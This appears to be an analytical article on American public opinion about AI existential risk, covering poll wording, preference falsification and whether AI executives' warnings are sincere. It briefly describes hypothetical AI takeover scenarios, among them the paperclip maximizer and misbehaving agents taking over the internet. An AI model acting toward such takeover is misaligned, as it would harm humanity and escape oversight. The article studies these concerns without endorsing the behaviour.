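# Social pressure, signalling and trade-off reasoning in public opinion on AI existential risk

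## The dispute, and what the polls measure

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In the usual account, engineers build a system far more capable than any human, its goals turn out to differ from what people want, and by the time anyone notices, nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a machine whose owners tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine eventually converts all available matter, including human bodies, into paper clips and the means of making them.

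Ten years ago, only a small, vocal circle worried about this. Mark O'Connell, in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), recalls listening to them in San Francisco, London and Oxford without believing them. He now finds their ideas in the headlines of the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. The immediate cause was the resignation in September 2026 of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at about 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with him and called for slower development.

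In most surveys taken in the same weeks, a majority of Americans expressed some fear for humanity. It is harder to judge how well those answers reflect what Americans believe. A person may say that AI threatens humanity because she has thought about it, because the pollster has just suggested it, or because saying so marks her as responsible or as hostile to technology companies. Another person may have the same fear but keep it to himself because it sounds like a film plot. Polls could therefore overstate or understate the public's real fear, and people who have thought hard about AI risk disagree about which error to worry about.

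### The "social stampede" and the replies to it

Bostrom himself raised the possibility that people could become too afraid of AI. In a 2023 interview with Flo Read of the British magazine UnHerd, he spent roughly the first four fifths of the time on the dangers of AI. He then said that people move in herds and that he worried about "a big social stampede to say negative things about AI", according to the passage reprinted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023).

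Bostrom welcomed the growing attention to AI's risks after decades of neglect, but he worried that speaking well of AI could become so stigmatised that nobody would dare to do it. The prevailing orthodoxy could then harden, partly because existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship make orthodoxies easier to enforce, and humanity might never develop more advanced AI. He called this result a "permafrost". Civilisation would then remain exposed to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, until one of them destroyed it.

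He put modest odds on all this. He thought the permafrost was unlikely, though more likely than it had seemed a year before. He reasoned that if the attitudes of the public and policymakers moved as far in each of the next few years as they had in the past year, the result would be something like a permanent ban. He said the level of concern in 2023 was still a little too low, and that the optimum was "slightly greater than what we currently have". He wanted concern to rise to that point and stop, but he doubted that anyone could control it so precisely, and he compared public alarm to a wrecking ball.

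Rob Bensinger replied for the other side. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders think that AI built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone. In his reply, which Mowshowitz also reprinted, he accepted that the risk of overshooting is real but called it "far smaller than the risk of undershooting", and said that underreaction would do far more harm. He expected some overreaction in any realistic future that goes well, because realistic futures are messy and taking too long over AI is one of the milder ways for a society to go wrong. He had already written in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would regard it as the worst catastrophe in history if humanity never built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

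Bostrom and Bensinger both treat a world without advanced AI as a catastrophe. Under the definition at the start of this section, it could even count as an existential one, since it might permanently forfeit most of what humanity could become. They disagree about likelihoods. Mowshowitz, who mostly sides with Bensinger, traces the disagreement first to how hard it would be to stop AI development. Anyone who thinks commercial and military incentives make a halt nearly impossible will worry little about a permanent one. Mowshowitz put the chance of preventing AGI indefinitely at more than 1% and, assuming that AGI is not especially hard to build and that civilisation holds together for some decades, at less than 10%. The second source of disagreement is the probability of disaster if AGI arrives soon, which Bensinger rates very high. The third is lock-in. Bostrom thinks a frightened society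 might stay frightened permanently, while Mowshowitz doubts that cultural attitudes last that long. Bostrom may also feel more urgency, because every decade without AI is another decade of exposure to engineered pandemics and similar risks.

Mowshowitz said that if he had to choose between never building AGI and building it at some risk of extinction, he would accept a risk somewhat above 2%, but nothing near 50%. He also argued that the right amount of public concern depends on how well a society turns concern into action. A modest level of worry is enough if officials respond with well-aimed measures, but if they respond crudely, the same protection takes much more worry and much of the response is wasted. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, expected society both to take dramatic steps that help little and to fail to take simple ones that would help a lot.

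Jordan Chase-Young, who posted the transcript of the interview, introduced it by saying that Bostrom regretted his focus on AI risk. Bostrom did say yes when Read asked him whether he regretted it, and then explained that the earlier shortage of concern had largely gone. *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, an opinion piece in The Daily Beast, called the interview an "about-face", although it also reported his view that concern was still too low. Bostrom's position that concern should rise a little and then stop rising fits neither side of the dispute, and readers treated it as support for the side it seemed to help.

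By 2026 Bostrom had shifted his emphasis further. He told *Wired* that he was a "fretful optimist", as Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports, and a working paper of his argues that for people now alive superintelligence may be worth a real chance of extinction. But in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with a Swiss news site, he still called the danger considerable and said it was widely recognised. The backlash comes up only in passing in an interview with Gulan Media (2026), as a possible objection to protecting the interests of digital minds. Such protection could feed a backlash that slows or halts AI, a much milder concern than a stampede.

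### Distortion, and three kinds of answer

To say that opinion is distorted, one needs something undistorted to compare it with. Here distortion means the gap between what people say and what they would say privately and with relevant information. The definition contains two gaps, and it helps to write them apart. Let *s* be the level of fear a person expresses, *p* the level she would express in private knowing only what she knows now, and *w* the level she would express in private once she had the relevant information. Then

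distortion = *s* − *w* = (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *w*).

The term (*s* − *p*) measures the effect of social pressure, and (*p* − *w*) measures the effect of ignorance. A positive total means too much expressed fear, and a negative total means too little. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a woman rates her fear at 7 among friends who all dislike AI, would say 5 in an anonymous questionnaire, and would settle on 6 after a week's reading. Her distortion is +1, the sum of +2 from social pressure and −1 from ignorance. Removing only the social pressure would move her to 5, which is as far from her informed view as 7 but on the other side. Distortions can also cancel across a population, so a national average can look about right even when hardly anyone is expressing their informed view.

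The definition doesn't address accuracy, since a fully informed public speaking in private could still be wrong about AI. Researchers also don't observe *w* directly. They can approximate it with briefings and discussion, but they have to choose what goes into the briefing, and a MIRI researcher and an AI executive would choose differently.

An ordinary poll yields only *s*, and the same answer can come from three different sources. It can report a considered belief, one that the person held before the survey and would defend after it. It can be made up on the spot by someone who has never weighed the matter and gives whatever answer seems reasonable. Or the person may give it for its social meaning, to show loyalty or seriousness, or to tell technology companies what she thinks of them. Considered beliefs should survive a change of wording and fit the person's other answers. Improvised answers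 should shift with the wording and become less common when the pollster offers "not sure" as an option. Answers given for their social meaning should depend on who is listening, and may be inconsistent with what else the person says or does.

### The polls of September and October 2026

Recent surveys cover three policies that are easy to confuse, and support for one is weak evidence of support for another. A slowdown means developing AI more slowly, a pause means stopping development for a limited time, and a ban means prohibiting it.

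The most recent figures on the pace of AI development come from AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that 64% of Americans described AI development as "too fast". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which carries a fuller text, adds that 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". These are judgements about speed, which imply some wish for a slowdown but don't refer to any policy.

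In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the remaining third were unsure or gave no answer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which carried these results, also reports that 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Asked to choose, 73% put safe development above staying ahead of other countries, and 23% put staying ahead first.

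The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September, at the height of the coverage of Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. Asked about the risk that AI destroys humanity, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those three groups add up to the 63% reported in headlines.

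CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points either way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. These results do not conflict with Politico's 48%, because people who would never accept a permanent halt may welcome a temporary pause.

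In a poll published in October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos included human extinction in a list of possible harms from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for human extinction.

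Reuters/Ipsos polled registered voters on the subject again over six days ending on 5 October. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, the highest figure of the season. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself, and CBS found the same ranking of concerns.

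### How one fear yields 33% and 63%

Most of the spread in the poll results between mid-September and October comes from where each pollster or headline writer set the threshold for counting someone as frightened. Americans' fear did not double or halve in that time.

If everyone has a rough sense of how likely AI is to end humanity, the percentage a poll finds depends on the threshold the pollster sets. A pollster who asks whether AI *could* end humanity counts everyone who puts the odds above nearly zero. One who counts only those who see a "high risk" sets a much higher threshold, and one who counts only "almost certain" sets it near the top. The same public, with the same spread of beliefs, will then produce lower percentages as the threshold rises, and the autumn polls show this pattern.

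| What the respondent had to say | Share | Poll | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico/Public First | The Blaze |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% | Reuters/Ipsos (registered voters) | CNA |
| At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% | Politico/Public First | The Blaze |
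| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | The Pulse of NH |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico/Public First | The Blaze |

The fourth row matters most. Without the 26% who answered "moderate", Politico's 63% falls to 37%, within four points of the ABC figure, so those answers account for most of the apparent disagreement between the two polls. They are also the hardest to interpret. "Moderate" was the most popular of the three answers among both Republicans and Democrats, and a middle option is the easiest choice for someone with no settled view.

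The headlines then left out the scale. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That is a fair inference from "moderate risk", but "could" and "one day" are weaker than "almost certain" and don't show how much risk respondents saw. The Common Dreams headline also turned a judgement of risk into a fear. Someone who read only the headline would not know that the 63% included people who thought the risk was moderate.

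The word "risk" is also ambiguous, because in ordinary speech it combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. Coxon, who resigned over a probability of about 10%, could honestly tick "moderate" because 10% is a low probability, or "high" because a 10% chance of everybody dying is appalling. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore fall on opposite sides of the ABC line. Quinnipiac's question about concern is even looser, since people can be concerned about things they think very improbable, such as house fires.

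The other items in a poll may also affect the answers. ABC asked respondents about extinction alongside hacking and job losses, which have already happened or seem imminent, and extinction may look remote by comparison. Respondents asked only about extinction are not given that comparison. It is only a guess, however, that the list lowered the 33% figure. To find out, a pollster would have to give a random half of the sample the list and the other half the single question.

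Two polls from 2023 show a starker contrast. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% chose AI. *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May in which 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The gap comes largely from the difference between the questions, not from a change in opinion over those few weeks. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 6% chance would choose nuclear war in the first poll and still answer yes in the second. The 4% therefore cannot be read as the share of Americans who took the danger seriously, nor the 61% as the share who ranked it near the top of their worries.

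All of these pollsters named the danger themselves, so their results don't show whether the fear was already on people's minds. The AP-NORC story also included longer interviews with a few Americans. A truck driver in Minnesota said his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*, and a science teacher in Utah spoke of AI's effects on children. A handful of interviews proves little, but these fit the ABC list, where the nearer harms came first.

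### Three years of nearly the same answer

Because wording changes the figures so much, only similar questions can show a trend. The Reuters/Ipsos polls come closest to a series. In May 2023, 61% of respondents saw AI as a threat to civilisation, and in October 2026, 62% saw it as a risk to the future of humankind, roughly the same as in August 2025. The 2023 and 2026 wordings differ somewhat, and the 2026 sample was of registered voters. These differences could mask a shift of a few points, but not a doubling.

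Other early polls found no less concern. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and that 72% wanted to slow AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up. The sponsor had an interest in such results, and the wording "could eventually" makes the claim very easy to agree with.

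Opinion on pace also looks steady across 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, eight months before AP-NORC's 64%. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that an Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71%. The differences between pollsters are larger than any change from winter to autumn. Even the weeks of extinction headlines had little effect. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that two samples of about 1,300 people could produce by chance.

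This is evidence against Bostrom's 2023 extrapolation, at least for the public. He imagined the previous year's change repeating every year, and in the answers to these questions it did not. However, nearly everyone who would say yes to a question with a low bar may have already done so by 2023, and people who said "could" then may say it now with far more conviction, which a yes-or-no tally does not measure. Bostrom also spoke of policymakers, and a ban on developing artificial superintelligence now has a prominent sponsor in Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a bill for one in September 2026. President Trump rejected it.

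The flat polling trend gives some support to Bensinger and Mowshowitz, who doubted that concern would lead to precautions by itself. Since 2023, about six in ten Americans have told Reuters/Ipsos that AI might put humanity's future at risk. Yet in October 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting the technology, and 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all.

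### Signs of improvised and expressive answers

Ipsos ran two polls on nearly the same subject within weeks of each other. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which leaves almost nobody undecided. In the September poll for Reuters, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were not sure or did not answer. The questions differ a little, since the Reuters poll asked about AI's impact now and the ABC poll asked about AI in general. Even so, it seems that many people form an opinion about AI and society only when a pollster presses them for one.

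More surprisingly, the undecided leaned towards "good" once they had to choose, if the Reuters and ABC samples are similar. Critics outnumbered admirers by more than three to one in the Reuters poll but by less than three to two in the ABC poll. Pew and AP-NORC make a similar pair. When Pew asked about the pace of AI, 16% were not sure, 19% said "about right" and 2% said "too slowly". AP-NORC's results leave almost no room for the unsure, and 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slowly", while the share saying "too fast" was practically unchanged. The polls in each pair were months apart and used different methods, so they only hint that improvised answers dilute the worry about AI in national polls rather than create it. Many people also have no view on regulation. In a survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% thought that federal AI rules would not go far enough,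 27% thought that they would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

In the ABC poll, many people who saw a high risk of human extinction from AI did not give the similarly extreme answers elsewhere that such a belief would seem to imply. The poll found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction, but only 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society. Even if the 33% included everyone in the 17%, about half of those who saw a high risk of extinction did not call AI extremely bad. Some may have been judging AI as it is today. Others may have chosen "high risk of extinction" to express a general dislike of AI, without meaning the phrase as Coxon would. Answers about benefits were also odd. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI makes everyday tasks easier, which many of its users would say it already does, and that is barely more than the share who saw a high risk of extinction. People who answer this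 way seem to be rating AI as a whole rather than the particular risk or benefit they were asked about.

Such answers need not come from fear of disapproval. The Politico and Reuters/Ipsos polls ran online, so respondents had no interviewer to impress or avoid shocking. This removes one source of pressure to exaggerate alarm when it is fashionable or hide it when it is embarrassing, but respondents can still use their answers to send a message.

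## Reputational signalling: stating a view for what it says about the speaker

Reputational signalling means stating a view partly for what it tells others about the speaker. People infer a speaker's values from her opinions. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone may seem far-sighted to one audience and a crank to another, and she usually has a fair idea beforehand which one she is facing. Signalling need not involve lying, since people also advertise views they really hold. The economist Timur Kuran studied the cases that do involve lying, and his account helps to show when social pressure will lead people to hide fear of AI and when it will lead them to feign it.

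### Kuran's model of public statements

Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social pressure. He coined the term in a 1987 article, according to doc.surf's *Preference falsification*, and developed its implications in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures".

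In Kuran's account, a public statement can benefit the speaker in three ways. She gets *intrinsic utility* from any effect the statement has on policy, *reputational utility* from other people's approval, and *expressive utility* from being honest about what she wants. Without expressive utility, it would be hard to explain why anybody defends a hopeless and unpopular view. In a passage reprinted in the newsletter post *Quick Take*, Kuran observes that people sometimes speak out knowing that they are powerless and will suffer for it, because they value "displaying personal integrity".

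For an ordinary citizen the intrinsic part is close to zero, because one more voice will not change how fast companies build AI. That leaves her weighing reputation against honesty. Suppose that everyone publicly either favours or opposes slowing AI, and let *s* now stand for the share of the speaker's audience that publicly favours it. Reputation is worth 10 times the share of the audience that publicly holds the view she states, and telling the truth is worth 3. A woman who privately favours slowing gets 10*s* + 3 if she says so and 10(1 − *s*) if she pretends to oppose it. She tells the truth when

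10*s* + 3 > 10(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* > 0.35.

Someone who privately opposes slowing AI gets 10(1 − *s*) + 3 from being honest and 10*s* from pretending to support it, so he starts to pretend when *s* rises above 0.65.

| Share publicly for slowing | Private supporter: honest / feigning | Private opponent: honest / feigning | Who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 / 8 | 11 / 2 | Supporters |
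| 50% | 8 / 5 | 8 / 5 | Nobody |
| 80% | 11 / 2 | 5 / 8 | Opponents |

The same pressure leads people to hide concern in the top row and feign it in the bottom one. It can also make public opinion almost useless as a guide to private opinion. Suppose 60% of a town privately want AI slowed. If everyone speaks honestly, public support is 60%, and at that level nobody has a reason to start lying. But if nobody publicly favours slowing, each supporter does better by keeping quiet, so public support stays at zero. If everybody publicly favours it, each opponent does better by going along, so support stays at 100%. A pollster who heard only public statements could therefore find 0%, 60% or 100% support in the same town.

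The numbers are invented. If reputation counted for half as much, supporters would state their real view once *s* reached 20%, and opponents would state theirs until it reached 80%. If honesty were worth more than 10, nobody would lie. Anonymity should have the same effect, because it removes the reputational term. The relevant audience in the model is whoever the speaker cares about, which is rarely the whole country. An engineer might face an *s* of 10% at work and 80% among her friends, and so state opposite views to the two groups.

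### Cheap and costly signals

Kuran's speakers gain approval because listeners believe them. Listeners who suspect a speaker has a motive to lie will discount what they hear, so even an honest speaker has trouble convincing them. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer could infer an applicant's ability from a degree even if the applicant had learned nothing by earning it. If studying is easier for able people, a hard enough degree is worth the effort only for them, so holding one shows ability. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, applies the principle to resolve, which a person can show by doing something that an unresolved person would probably find too burdensome.

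An act can distinguish sincere speakers from insincere ones only if the insincere lose more by it. Suppose that a reputation for worrying about extinction is worth 5 units to the head of an AI company. Writing an essay takes 1 unit of effort whether or not he means it, so the sincere and the insincere both write essays. Holding back a finished model loses him 8 units in sales, but an executive who really fears the model gets back 4 in danger avoided. His net loss of 4 is less than the 5 he gains in reputation, so he holds the model back. An executive who is only pretending would lose 8 to gain 5, so he does not. An expensive publicity campaign would not separate the two, since it costs both the same.

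A statement that is easy to make still gives some evidence of whether the speaker is sincere. Suppose 90% of sincere executives and 60% of insincere ones would sign a declaration. A reader who thought an executive had a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that to 60% on seeing the signature. If 50% of sincere executives and 10% of insincere ones would take a more demanding step, seeing an executive take it should raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to 83%.

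CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes *sunk costs*, which the sender bears from the start, from *tying hands*, where the sender makes a public commitment and loses something only by breaking it. Its examples of tying hands include promises to test and evaluate AI models. Such a promise is a weak signal if outsiders cannot tell whether the sender has kept it.

### The charge that extinction warnings are marketing

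Unlike Kuran's ordinary citizen, the head of an AI company can affect legislation and her company's share price by what she says, so she has material reasons to speak as well as reputational ones. Critics think those reasons explain why people who build AI keep warning about extinction.

Some people regard warnings about AI risk as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and power attracts investors and ambitious engineers. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lends this some support. In that conversation, Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, argues that the leading companies spent about five years using risk-heavy messages to recruit talent and investors, and that their reassurances now sound like a reversal. The company in the lead also has the least to lose if everyone slows down.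 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, was preparing to list its shares and was talking of a $30 trillion market.

Others think the warnings steer regulation. The fullest version of this argument comes from Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). In this account, European politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms, and the EU's AI Act threatened company profits. Executives then began to talk about the end of civilisation. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating their language and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. A related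 suspicion draws on the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* offers this theory as an answer to President Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful stories of dangerous AI were and promoted them than that they devised a plan. He notes that the nuclear industry never tried anything similar and always played down its dangers. That makes the AI companies' behaviour odd, but it is also a reason to doubt that frightening the public is good business, since the nuclear industry had decades to discover the tactic. His strongest evidence is the moratorium on new language models that Elon Musk and others called for in March 2023, which none of the executives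 who signed went on to observe. But an executive could sincerely want everyone to stop and see no point in stopping alone.

The two versions of the charge are also in tension. An executive who is only advertising should avoid rules that could keep the product off the market, while one who wants to burden rivals should ask for rules that her own company can easily meet. The rules the executives ask for are therefore better evidence of their motives than how alarming they sound.

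Their defenders give three main replies. One is that the warnings predate the companies. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to research on AI's risks that he joined in 2016, well before he co-founded Anthropic. This history makes it unlikely that either man invented the fear to sell a product, but it is weaker evidence about what they emphasise now. Altman was soon recruiting for a laboratory whose stated purpose rested on the fear, and the 2016 research concerned accidents with machine-learning systems, not extinction.

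The defenders also point to sacrifices. Anthropic held back its first chatbot until a rival had released a comparable one, and Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check his claim. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, sometimes does not, and at other times acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

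People can keep building AI while honestly expecting a serious chance of disaster, though critics often argue that anyone who believed the warnings would stop. Sun found many researchers who think that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that they can do more good by working at the frontier. Others think the possible benefits justify the danger, and some want a financial stake in the outcome.

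The most persuasive reply is that some leaders support rules that would bind their own companies. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. He opposes letting a federal law stop states from going further and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, whereas someone using regulation to protect their own company would ask for both.

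Regulatory capture remains possible because a large company can absorb paperwork that would put a small one out of business. The California and New York laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, which should prevent this, but Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that startups dispute that the exemption spares them the burden. Amodei also wants AI companies to be able to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which could require relief from antitrust law. Economists would normally be suspicious of competitors who ask to limit competition, even for a good reason.

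### The 2023 statement, the 2026 letter and the 2026 essay

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They risked very little by signing, because they made no promises, accepted no rules, and signed together, so none of them stood out as alarmist. An executive would have signed whether he wanted publicity or was deeply worried about AI, so the signatures don't show which was the case.

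Kayser-Bril describes the statement as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out the many academics who signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most of these academics had no AI product to sell, so the charge that the statement was advertising fits them poorly. They did have reputations to consider, and in 2023 talking about extinction could still make a scientist look foolish, though less so when Hinton had signed too.

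The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came from frontier lab employees. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories warned that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Signing was safe for most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, Amodei signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A junior researcher at Anthropic might have found refusing more awkward than signing. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed in the first day or so, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google (including DeepMind), according to a tally that Mowshowitz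 reproduces. That ranking may reflect belief, since Anthropic attracts people who are worried about AI, or it may reflect Amodei's own signature. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so employees who did not sign the letter did not necessarily disagree with it.

The anonymous signatures are more informative. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Signing anonymously wins no public approval, so Kuran's reputational term cannot explain it. The anonymity also suggests that some employees still saw a risk in signing openly, even after their companies had endorsed the letter, although others may simply dislike publicity. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote a letter criticising their companies' confidentiality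 agreements, and The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. The drop from almost half to nearly a quarter is consistent with speaking out having become less risky, but 13 people is a very small sample, and criticising one's employer is riskier than joining it in a petition.

The organisers attracted many of the signatories by wording the letter mildly. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling" in a commentary that Mowshowitz reprints. He objected to phrases such as "may need" and to a mention of emerging risks, which the public could take to mean hacking and the signatories could take to mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it wise, because fewer people would have signed a stronger letter. But milder wording also attracts people with weaker beliefs, so each signature reveals less. Mowshowitz concludes that the employees are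 "terrified", which the letter's text does not establish. Some of them are, judging from their comments, but a person could agree with every line of the letter and still think disaster unlikely. Jacob Coxon signed the letter, and his resignation from Anthropic about seven weeks later gave the public far more evidence of his beliefs than his signature had.

In September, Amodei put his own name to a more demanding position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet. He acknowledges that his company, Anthropic, has had milder incidents of its own and has faced accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Most of the essay is still a weak signal by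 Spence's standard, because Anthropic gives up none of its lead unless the others slow down too. The limits on speed depend on agreement among companies and then among governments.

The exception is his promise, made without waiting for anyone else, to give outside evaluators the same access to the company as employees. This is a good candidate for a separating signal, because inspection should hurt a company more if it has something to hide. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk replied to the essay with "Dario is right" but made no commitment, while Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

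In October, Anthropic began to deliver on its commitment by giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which removes one reason to judge it favourably. In November, Mowshowitz nevertheless said that the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". His reason was that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and the laboratories were not granting access to everything an employee would see. If he is right, openness has some of the same disadvantages for honest and dishonest companies, so the signal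 distinguishes them less well than it first appears.

The evaluators are decent evidence that Amodei takes the danger seriously, and better evidence than his 2023 signature. They are weaker evidence of whether he would sacrifice Anthropic's lead. He could also be sincere and still propose the kind of slowdown that suits his company. Karpf grants, at least for argument's sake, that the concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would hold even if the concern were proven sincere.

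### Status in San Francisco, Washington and AI safety circles

Most people who talk about AI risk don't run a company, and the rewards they respond to are social. Sun reports that by June 2026 "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It implies a timid pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Prestige goes to founders who sound reckless, such as those of Mechanize, a startup that promises to automate all human labour. The summary of her interview calls this "vice signalling". She thinks it steers impressionable young people away from safety work and towards making AI more capable. She believes technical safety research is better protected from the stigma, partly because Hinton and other eminent scientists have raised the alarm. She worries more about journalism, where some writers use the same language to mock people who believe in existential risk,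 and jobs offer less pay and support than technical work.

In private, people told her about concerns they do not usually share publicly. When she asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said that they had no idea and that it was a scary time, but they were talking about jobs. Other private remarks suggested less concern. One influential person told her that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what happens to humans next year. Researchers may hide fear from one audience, but some also hide indifference to human survival from another. We cannot tell from her interviews which is more common.

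In Washington the same label works as a partisan insult. Sun argues that figures on the technology right, including the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics, so a Republican who raised the subject risked sounding like the other side. But the pressure can ease quickly. Between her visits in February and March 2026, she saw policymakers go from dismissing AI as a parlour trick to looking for ideas, because constituents had begun to worry.

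The July letter suggests that the label may deter people more than the belief does. Several of the industry's most senior scientists signed its warning about losing control. Its drafters avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown" in favour of "pacing". Even so, one signatory at OpenAI, Vie McCoy, felt the need to reassure "accelerationist followers", who want AI built as fast as possible, with a promise to fight against pausing forever. That comment addresses two audiences with different values of *s*.

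Among people who work on AI safety, social pressure can push people to express more alarm. They often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Soares describes expert opinion as split between those who say 2–20% and those who say 90% or more, so giving a number can show which camp the speaker belongs to. Speakers seldom specify what counts as doom or by what date, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards, so they gain little from being accurate and may gain a good deal from agreeing with their friends. Accelerationists can signal their own allegiance by answering zero or joking about *Terminator*.

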